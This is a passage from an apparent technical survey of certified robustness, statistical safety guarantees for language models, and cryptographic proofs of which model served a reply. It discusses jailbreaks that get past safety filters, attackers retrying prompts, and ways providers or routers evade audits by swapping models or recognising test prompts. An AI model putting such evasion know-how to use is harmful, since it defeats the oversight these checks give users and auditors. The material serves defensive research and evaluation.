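where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

With two labels, the radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among classifiers with the same pA, the top label's probability falls most for one with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift, where it drops from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

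The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit for pA, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. This statistical guarantee holds for any change an attacker chooses within the radius, because the defender controls the noise.

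In 2019 this was the only certified defence that worked on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%. A change of size 1 can turn one colour value from minimum to maximum, or alter 1,000 values by 8 out of 255. Certifying an image took 110 seconds, and larger radii quickly require many more noisy copies of the image. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ.

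Text is harder to smooth because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens. SmoothLLM, an early method for chatbots, instead changes random characters in the prompt and combines the resulting replies. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) always fails once k or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one, but the resulting guarantee also depends on how future attacks behave.

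Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid such assumptions in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They smooth a safety filter for text-image pairs by replacing tokens at random and adding noise to the image. They prove that the filter will keep flagging an unsafe pair even if an attacker alters the image slightly and appends a few tokens. Among 100 pairs for which some certificate was possible, the guarantee covered about three appended tokens on average, and it covered almost no pairs at five or more. If the attacker could also replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to a third of a token, since changing one or two words is often enough to make a message harmless or harmful.

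Even this protection has drawbacks. The smoothed filter flags a message if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, so a false alarm on one copy in 20,000 would be enough to block a harmless message. Certifying one pair takes about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. An attacker can also append many more than three tokens.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control tunes a system so that its average risk stays below a chosen target. It assumes nothing about how the system works, but it requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the test inputs. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies it to language models in two parts.

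One part changes how the model writes. After each complete claim, a guardrail model (a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text) scores the text so far. If the text scores as too unsafe, the system deletes the last claim and generates another. If the replacements keep failing, it adds random noise to the model's stored calculations so that the model writes something different.

The other part certifies the result. The examiner runs the whole system on N prompts, and the guardrail model gives each reply a risk score between 0 and 1. Let a be the average score. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at most the value b above a that solves

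a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

With 1,000 prompts, an average score of 5% and 95% confidence, b is 6.9%. Kang and colleagues calculate a second valid limit and use whichever is lower. If every score is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/N), the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit.

An examiner who tries many settings and keeps the best-looking one may have been lucky. Kang and colleagues therefore split δ among the settings, so that the chance of wrongly certifying any of them stays below δ. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same correction, with Clopper-Pearson limits, to choose the instructions for a guardrail model.

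In tests on two Llama models given harmful requests with attack text added, every setting certified for a 10% risk target had a measured risk below 10%. The faster version of the method generated a reply in under five seconds. A simpler alternative, generating ten replies and keeping the safest, took more than 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

The proof limits only the average risk, though the theorem's wording could suggest that each reply is safe with high probability. An average risk of 10% could mean that one reply in ten is entirely unsafe. The same guardrail model filters the replies and scores them, so if it fails to detect some kind of harm, the system lets that harm through and counts it as safe.

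### The judge of harm

Every limit in this section is a limit on how often the judge flags an output as harmful. In most of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a short list of words. For the bank-robbery prompt, the list included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned guns would have counted as harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and manual attacks use the same judges, so if the judges are unreliable, all safety testing is unreliable. That is fair, but people don't usually call a benchmark score a guarantee. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk, because users expect more than the certificate covers.

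It is better to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has people label a small set of replies and uses these labels to estimate how often the judge flags harmful replies (TPR) and harmless ones (FPR). To test whether the harm rate is below α, the examiner checks whether the judge's flag rate is below FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α. For example, if a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones, a harm rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 2.88%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expert labels with many cheap ones to estimate a failure rate.

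This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. With the same judge, a harm rate of 0.053% corresponds to a flag rate of 2.05%, while a harmless model would have a flag rate of 2.00%. A small set of human labels cannot measure the judge's error rates precisely enough to tell these apart. A judge that never raises false alarms would avoid this problem, but it might still miss harm. If it misses half of all harmful replies, the limit after 1,000 clean samples doubles to 1.06%. Measuring how many it misses requires harmful replies, which a well-trained model rarely produces.

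Wadhwa and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the judge's strictness. As they raised the toxicity score that counts as a violation from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky prompts out of 318 fell from 243 to 201 for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at zero for Qwen3-4B. Large differences between models therefore persist when the threshold changes, though this test can't reveal harm that the classifier fails to recognise at any threshold.

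### Typical prompts and an attacker's prompts

A limit for one prompt applies only to that prompt and the sampling settings used. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about Wi-Fi tools, the judge flagged none of the samples at temperature 0.8 and between 5% and 10% at temperature 1.0.

Drawing prompts at random from ordinary use gives a broader result, but only about the average. If 10,000 such prompts all get harmless replies, the limit is 0.053%, but there may still be a phrase that always makes the model comply. If ordinary users type that phrase once in a billion prompts, it adds almost nothing to the average, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

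An attacker can also keep trying. After 10,000 clean replies to one prompt, the examiner can't rule out a harm rate of 0.053%. At that rate, an attacker who sends the prompt another 10,000 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Defenders of statistical guarantees can answer by including attacks in the distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues combined each request with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts, drew 300 of the combinations at random and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that were risky. In the privacy task, a combination was risky if the model gave out a real leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations were risky for every model. This is strong evidence of a problem, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A low figure would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the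 next attack may look nothing like those tested. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of query or attack could undermine their guarantee, and suggest that future methods update the certificate as conditions change.

The limits also hold only for the model the examiner tested. Wadhwa and colleagues propose that developers publish the certified rate alongside an open model, so that anyone who downloads the weights can recalculate it. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't recalculate the rate or tell from a reply whether the certified model wrote it.

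## The case for proving which model ran

A certified failure rate, a benchmark score and an auditor's report each describe one set of weights. If the provider uses different weights to answer customers, none of these findings applies to the answers they get. More testing doesn't help, because the provider chooses which model the testers test.

Someone other than the provider may swap the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions routing services that secretly pass requests to another model to save money, and attackers who alter the stream of tokens. Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A court that wants to know which model gave harmful advice would probably have to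 rely on the provider's logs. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a log shows that a request took place but not which weights answered it. Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic changed how its service handled some questions about developing frontier language models, without showing users. After a public outcry, Anthropic made the change visible. Its model Fable now hands such questions to another model, Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens.

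### From a network to arithmetic

Suppose a server runs the small network on two requests, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and has to prove the results.

*Committing to the weights.* The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. In *Sable* this is the root of a Merkle tree. A program hashes the weights in blocks, then repeatedly hashes those hashes together until only one, the root, is left. Anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute the root and confirm which model it belongs to. For a secret model, customers need someone who has examined the weights, such as an auditor, to vouch for which model the commitment belongs to.

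*Quantising the numbers.* The proof system works with whole numbers, so the server multiplies each number by a power of two and rounds. Multiplying by 4 turns 0.5 into 2 and 0.25 into 1. The first layer then becomes a product of two matrices, where each column of X is one request:

- W, the weights, has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).
- X, the inputs, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).
- Z = W·X, the result, has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1).

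Dividing Z by 4 gives the familiar values, such as 0.75 and 0.25 for the first request.

All arithmetic takes place in a finite field, modulo a prime number p, so counting past p − 1 returns to 0. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the whole method can depend on a check at one random point, which will almost always expose a difference.

The wrap-around could also let a server prove something false. With p = 7, the sum 3 + 4 is 0, so a server could "prove" that a neuron with the value 7 had the value 0. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433 and limits every quantity so that no equation can hold only because of wrap-around. The margins are not large, since adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach a quarter of p.

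### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but checking a claimed answer takes far fewer. To check a claim that W·X = Z using Freivalds' method, the checker picks a random column vector r and compares W·(X·r) with Z·r.

With r = (5, 7), X·r is (17, 19) and W·(X·r) is (36, −2). Z·r is also (36, −2), so Z passes the check. If the server had changed the last entry of Z from −1 to 0, Z·r would be (36, 5) and the check would fail. A wrong Z passes for at most one in p choices of r. For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute W·X.

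However, the checker needs W for this, and W is secret. In the sum-check protocol, the checker avoids the problem by asking about a random blend of the matrix's entries. If the rows are numbered 0 and 1, "row u" means (1 − u) times row 0 plus u times row 1, and columns work the same way. Row u is an actual row when u is 0 or 1, and a mix of the two rows at any other value.

1. The server commits to Z. Only then does the checker pick random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. Row 2 of Z is −1·(3, 3) + 2·(1, −1) = (−1, −5), and column 3 of that is −2·(−1) + 3·(−5) = −13. The server states this value.
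2. By the rule for matrix products, −13 has to be a sum of two terms, one for each value of the middle index k. Row 2 of W is (1, −3), or 1 − 4k. Column 3 of X is (−1, 4), or −1 + 5k. The server multiplies these and sends g(k) = −1 + 9k − 20k².
3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = −1 − 12 = −13.
4. The checker picks another random number, say k = 4, and calculates g(4) = −285. This has to equal the blend of W at (2, 4), which is −15, times the blend of X at (4, 3), which is 19. It does.

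The checker has used only two numbers from the matrices, −15 and 19. The server supplies the −15 by opening its commitment to the weights at a single blend, and a zero-knowledge system hides even that number. The 19 is a claim about the layer's input, which the server proves from the layer before. The server continues backwards through the layers in this way until it reaches the prompt, which the checker knows.

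If the server commits to the false Z with 0 in the corner, its blend is −7 instead of −13. The server must then send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −7, such as −1 + 9k − 14k². At k = 4 this gives −189, but the true product is still −285. In general, a false Z passes the check with probability at most 4/p, or about one in 500 million with *Sable*'s prime. A server that can retry millions of times a second would eventually get a false Z accepted, so *Sable* draws its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

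Larger matrices need more rounds, one for each binary digit of k, so a middle dimension of 4,096 takes 12 rounds. The server can complete these rounds without exchanging messages with the checker by deriving each "random" number from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The checker later recomputes the same hashes.

### Looking up everything else

ReLU and softmax are not low-degree polynomials. For such functions, the system uses a public table of permitted pairs (z, h), and the server proves that every pair it used is in the table. The example uses (3, 3) twice, (1, 1) once and (−1, 0) once.

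In the lookup argument called LogUp, a random β turns each pair into a single number a = z + βh. The server counts how often it used each table entry, and calls that count m. It then proves, at a random α, that

sum of 1/(α − a) over all lookups = sum of m/(α − a) over all table entries.

A forged pair such as (−1, 1) adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. But if the same forged pair appeared p times, its terms would add up to p/(α − a), which is 0 in the field, and the check would miss the forgery. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, far more than p. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰.

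Rounding needs its own conditions. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the server must divide the result v by some B and supply a quotient q and remainder r with v = qB + r. For v = 7 and B = 4, the right answer is q = 1 and r = 3. Without the condition that r lies between 0 and B − 1, the server could also claim q = 5 and r = −13. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, note that attackers have forged transactions in other zero-knowledge systems by exploiting missing conditions of this kind.

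The common frameworks have the opposite problem and generate many conditions that other conditions already imply. Xue and colleagues use abstract interpretation, the method behind AI2, to find which conditions are safe to drop. On average, they removed a quarter of the conditions and cut proving time by a third.

Finally, the customer receives the reply and the proof, and runs a program that checks the proof by recomputing the hashes, testing the polynomials and verifying the openings of the commitment. The program then accepts or rejects the proof.

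### Costs in late 2026

zkCNN (2021) applied sum-check to image networks. zkLLM (2024) extended this approach to language models by adding lookups and a protocol for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. It could produce a proof for models of up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that proving took 388 seconds, checking took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was 183 kB.

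In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that zkLLM covered only parts of the computation, such as softmax. Their own system proves a whole reply. The prover can wait until the model has finished writing and then certify the complete sequence, which avoids encoding the token-by-token generation. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

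In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. By November, several proof systems worked on models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, each using a single graphics processor.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable, August | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | noze |
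| FlashProve, November | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 | 18.78 MB | About 17 s | Pogorelec |
| Sable, November | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | *Sable* |

Attestable, a start-up, labels its figures alpha results. It has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot check whether the proofs are sound. FlashProve, from Anthropic and several universities, is open source. Proving its 400-billion-weight model is feasible because the model is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 17 billion weights for each token. The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) is designed for a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. It proves small pieces and merges them into one proof of constant size.

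The speeds are not directly comparable because the proofs cover different things. *Sable* proves every token of a reply, as well as the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but by default checks only the one token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a provider could pass off a truncated reply as complete. However, FlashProve hides the weights, whereas a provider that used *Sable* with a secret model would reveal the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

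Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times ordinary serving per processor, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, which comes to 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Xue and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which the overhead was 10,000 times or more.

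Customers don't need a proof for every reply, though. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor picks requests after they have been answered and the provider reconstructs the proofs for those. If a provider swaps models on 1% of requests, 500 random picks have a 99.3% chance of including at least one swap. For a service with a million requests, 500 proofs at 72 times the normal cost of a request would add less than 4% to the computing bill. This seems to me the most realistic use of these systems at present, as long as the provider cannot predict the picks and a missing proof counts as a failure.

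### The model that providers actually run

The FlashProve and *Sable* proofs apply to an integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version for the proof to match. According to noze, Attestable converts only the matrix multiplications to integers. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Finished answers are less affected. On two newer Qwen3 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original's.

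*FlashProve-Next* leaves the provider's software unchanged. The server records its intermediate values as it runs, then proves that a random selection of steps is correct to within ordinary rounding error. With the default settings, detection is guaranteed only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. If half the steps are wrong, each random pick has an even chance of exposing the provider. With 105 picks, the provider has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection and would almost certainly fail even after 2⁶⁴ attempts.

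That threshold catches crude cheating, such as sending the whole request to a smaller model, but it wouldn't catch a provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of picks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. The software is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with just 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

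### What the alternatives require people to trust

*Hardware attestation* is already in commercial use. A chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key from its manufacturer. The overhead is low, and the signature shows what ran on which machine, which a proof of inference cannot show. Customers have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. Nvidia's document on its H100 chips excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze notes. This exclusion is serious because a dishonest provider may have the chips in its own building.

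*Recomputation* needs no special hardware, but whoever does it must have the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they would have to trust a third party that does. Even with all three, two people who run the model honestly can get different outputs.

Sampling and hardware both make it harder to check an output by running the model again. Without the random seed used in sampling, a checker can see that a token was a plausible choice but not that the sampling rule chose it. Hardware matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors change the order depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they handle at once. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny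 difference can change which one is chosen, and that changes the text on which every later token is based.

Rounding differences can change the text a model produces, so a checker who demands identical text would accuse honest providers, while one who allows differences could miss some cheating. *TOPLOC* instead compares compact fingerprints of the network's intermediate values, which change little when only the rounding differs. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, across several types of processor.

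*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* needs even less work from the checker. The server commits to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the server has to reveal the weights along the path, and nobody checks the rest of the computation for that reply.

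*Statistical identity tests* need only the model's replies. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides from samples whether a source of text matches a known distribution to within a chosen tolerance. The result is theoretical, and the paper's reduction covers a one-layer transformer.

Such tests are weak at detecting occasional substitution. If a provider swaps models on 1% of requests, the overall distribution of replies moves by at most 0.02 on the paper's distance measure, which has a maximum of 2. A test with a wider tolerance than that will miss the substitution. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also answer them with the right model. Even a perfect test only checks the overall distribution, so it cannot show which model produced a particular reply.

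*Ownership proofs* are meant to show whether somebody copied a model. In *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023), the owner trains a hidden string of bits, called a watermark, into the network. Certain secret inputs then produce internal values that give the string when multiplied by a secret matrix. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a suspect model contains the string without revealing the inputs or the matrix, and anyone can check the proof in under a second. *ZKROWNN* assumes that the owner follows the protocol. Otherwise the proof would mean little, because somebody could choose the matrix afterwards to get almost any string from almost any network. Even if the owner follows the protocol, a watermark can survive retraining, so it cannot show that a reply came from one exact set of weights.

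Proofs of inference require the least trust of these methods, because customers don't have to trust a chip maker, a third party or the provider. They still have to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the checking program. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

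### What a valid proof leaves unproved

A valid proof can accompany a false answer, just as it can accompany the poison instructions mentioned earlier. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its provider can prove that the model produced the answer, but the proof is not evidence that the answer is true.

A proof of which model ran does not show that the model was well trained. Peng and colleagues treat training and testing as separate statements, each with its own proof. A proof of training shows that the weights came from a stated procedure on committed data, and a proof of testing shows that a reported score came from a stated test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for language models. Even a proof of training would not show that the training data were accurate or that the procedure was good. The committed weights may not even be equivalent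 to the large model that the provider advertises. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that compute only what a small model would.

Proving which model ran still does not establish that its input was genuine. A proof that a model found no tumour in a scan does not show that the scan belongs to the patient, or that nobody edited it. *FlashProve-Next* likewise does not guarantee the truth of anything that outside tools feed into the model. It does cover hidden instructions that the provider adds to the customer's prompt, because the provider has to commit to those in advance. A simpler system that proves only that a given prompt produces a given reply cannot show what the full prompt contained.

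A provider could invent a prompt, run the model on it and produce a valid proof of a conversation that no customer had. A court, or anyone else who wasn't part of the conversation, would therefore also need evidence that the customer sent the prompt, such as the customer's digital signature on the request.

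## Whether proofs can reach the size of language models

Proofs of inference already work for a model with 400 billion weights, but the largest language model whose output researchers have tried to certify over a region of inputs appears to be GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Proofs over a region are harder because they have to cover every computation that the region allows, while a proof of inference follows a single computation in which every number is fixed. Covering every computation is especially hard for transformers, the networks behind almost all language models.

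### Why transformers are hard to bound

A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2), and updates these lists layer by layer. The attention step updates each token's list using information from other tokens. It multiplies a "query" from one token by a "key" from another to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' "values".

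In the ReLU networks described earlier, each layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so a tool has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. A linear relaxation needs a flat surface that lies on or above q·k everywhere in this square. Both 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k work. Each is exact along two edges of the square and too high elsewhere. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, but the first surface gives 3.

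Taking the smaller of the two surfaces at each point would give a much tighter bound, but the result is no longer flat. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the smaller of two bounds a and b as a − ReLU(a − b). A tool can then use the adjustable slopes it already has for ReLUs, which here means mixing the two surfaces in whatever proportion gives the best final bound. An equal mix gives the constant 1. On most of 1,400 problems from ten small sentiment classifiers, this was more precise than an earlier method that always used the first surface. Liu and colleagues still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

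Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so changing one score changes every weight. If two tokens each have a score between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is exactly 10, because the weights always add up to 1. A tool that treats the weights as unrelated gets an output between 5.4 and 14.6, because it allows both weights to be small or large together.

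*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the best possible bound for a tool that has only a separate range for each score. The output is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values get their highest allowed scores and all the others get their lowest. Only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, so K tokens leave K + 1 cases to try. For a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the bound raised the share of images certified from 20% to 78% at a pixel change of 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

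In their synthetic tests, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. Some of that fall may reflect genuine fragility, since the average margin remaining after the best attack also shrank, from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.07 with 32. Tightening the bounds, however, requires information beyond these ranges, such as how the scores vary together.

Layer normalisation, another standard step, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, the division produces an enormous range. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report interval bounds about 10¹⁵ wide. They narrow the bounds by using the fact that no number in a normalised list of d numbers can be larger than √(d − 1), which is 27.7 for GPT-2. The designers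 of the VNN-COMP vision transformers avoided the problem by using a different kind of normalisation. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers also kept those networks to two or three layers.

Depth makes these problems worse, because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify which token gets the most attention in a test network with four layers, compared with 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2. When they passed sets of possible values through the network one layer at a time, they certified 12.5% of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. Yet attacks had failed to change the answer in 95% of cases at the third layer and 80% at the fourth.

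### GPT-2 at very small distances

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the whole of GPT-2 as one function. They ask whether the most likely next token stays the same if every number in every embedding can change by up to ε.

1. At the original input, they calculate how quickly the scores of the 20 most likely next tokens change with each input number. This gives a straight-line approximation of the entire network.
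2. They keep the input directions with the largest effects and put everything else, including the error of the approximation, into an extra term.
3. They check that the top token still beats the other 19 in the worst case. Movements that the scores have in common cancel out in this comparison.
4. For the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, they limit how far the network's last internal vector can move and check that no token could overtake the leader.

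They also tested BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million weights they had trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table compares the share of inputs they certified with the share on which their attacks failed.

| ε | BERT-tiny, certified | BERT-tiny, attacks failed | GPT-2, certified | GPT-2, attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
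| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

The GPT-2 figures come from 50 inputs at each distance, and each input took about 22 seconds of computing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to 40% mainly to step 4, and infer that 90% of inputs would pass the comparison with the top 20 tokens alone.

Size is already a problem for the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. They certified only the attention in its second layer. At ε = 0.0005, they succeeded in 41% of cases, whereas attacks had failed in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

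These distances are tiny compared with any change to the text. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. The larger two values of ε are 3% to 7% of that distance, and 1% to 2% of the 0.106 between a typical token and its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same measurement for GPT-2. If its tokens are spaced similarly, each certified region contains only one real text, the original, and running the model once on that text already shows its output. The certificate would matter against an attacker who can feed altered embeddings directly into the network, but somebody typing into a chatbot can't do that.

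### What a sampled error term does to "sound"

The GPT-2 method would be sound in the verification sense only if the error term in step 2 and the limit in step 4 were proven upper limits. Zhang and colleagues estimate both from samples. For step 4, they run the network on 20 randomly changed inputs and double the largest movement of the internal vector.

In earlier drafts they multiplied by 1.5, and attacks changed the next token in two certified cases. With a factor of 2 for GPT-2, no attack contradicted a certificate in 450 tests across the two models. That is reasonable evidence of robustness, but it isn't a proof, because the largest movement may occur at a point nobody sampled. It also isn't a statistical guarantee of the kind described earlier, because those guarantees limit how often something happens, while this error term has to hold at the worst point in a space with thousands of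 dimensions.

A proven limit on the approximation error exists, but on the four-layer test network it was 75 to 2,000 times the sampled estimate. Using it for GPT-2 would probably leave few certificates, if any. So the paper's claim that all its certified results are sound is too strong for the GPT-2 outputs.

In GPT-2's first layer, the method doesn't need the sampled estimate. At ε = 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified in 85.4% of cases that the token with the most attention would keep at least a fifth of it, but the attacks left this property intact in only 44.8% of cases. If the certificates were sound, the first figure could not exceed the second. Either the two figures measure different things or many of the certificates are wrong.

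### Regions made of real sentences

A more useful region would contain sentences that people might write. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build one from synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has almost 10 million variants, and ten such shapes cover them all. The shapes also contain points between the synonyms that don't correspond to any text, so a tool may fail to prove a property because of inputs that can't occur.

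Ladner and Althoff cannot yet propagate such a region through all of GPT-2, because the bounds become too loose. They verify one layer at a time, building each layer's region from the internal values that sampled sentences produce there. They use a tool to bound how far a "replacement network" can differ from the original. Researchers use these simpler networks to interpret what a layer is doing.

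They also set out a plan for combining the separate proofs into a proof about the whole model, which works if every possible output of one block lies inside the region verified for the next. For now the verified regions are too small for this. At GPT-2's layer 6, the region was about a fifth of the size needed.

Better bounds may not be enough for this kind of region. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time. No tool can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, because it doesn't. But a changed token is not always a mistake, since "strong" might lead to "coffee" where "powerful" leads to "engine". A sensible property would have to allow for such changes, which makes it harder to write down.

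One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, involves language. It supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track, and the best tool, α,β-CROWN, left at most three of them unsettled. But the benchmark's network is a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. The inputs are a numerical summary of the sentence, produced by a language model that the proof doesn't cover. If that model gives a harmless rewording a very different summary, the reworded sentence can fall outside the certified region.

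### All texts up to a given length

The most ambitious claim would cover every possible prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts are possible. Agarwal and colleagues point out that to verify such a claim, anyone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, test every text, because the model could misbehave on the one left out. This argument doesn't apply to tools that read the weights, but they still face the worst-case hardness described earlier.

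One way to avoid enumeration is to replace the model with a simpler one, called a weighted automaton. It has a limited number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a certain weight. Because the states are limited, simple algebra can cover texts of every length. Suppose that at each step a model writes a banned word with probability 1%, stops with probability 10%, and otherwise writes an allowed word and continues. The probability that the banned word ever appears, in a text of any length, is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 9.1%.

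Agarwal and colleagues describe how to approximate a one-layer transformer by such an automaton. They first rewrite attention as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then make a table of its outputs for every possible beginning of a text combined with every possible ending, each up to a cut-off length, and compress the table into a small number of states. Making the table again requires enumerating the possible texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a cut-off of two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. A result about the automaton applies to the transformer only if somebody can prove a limit on how much their outputs differ.

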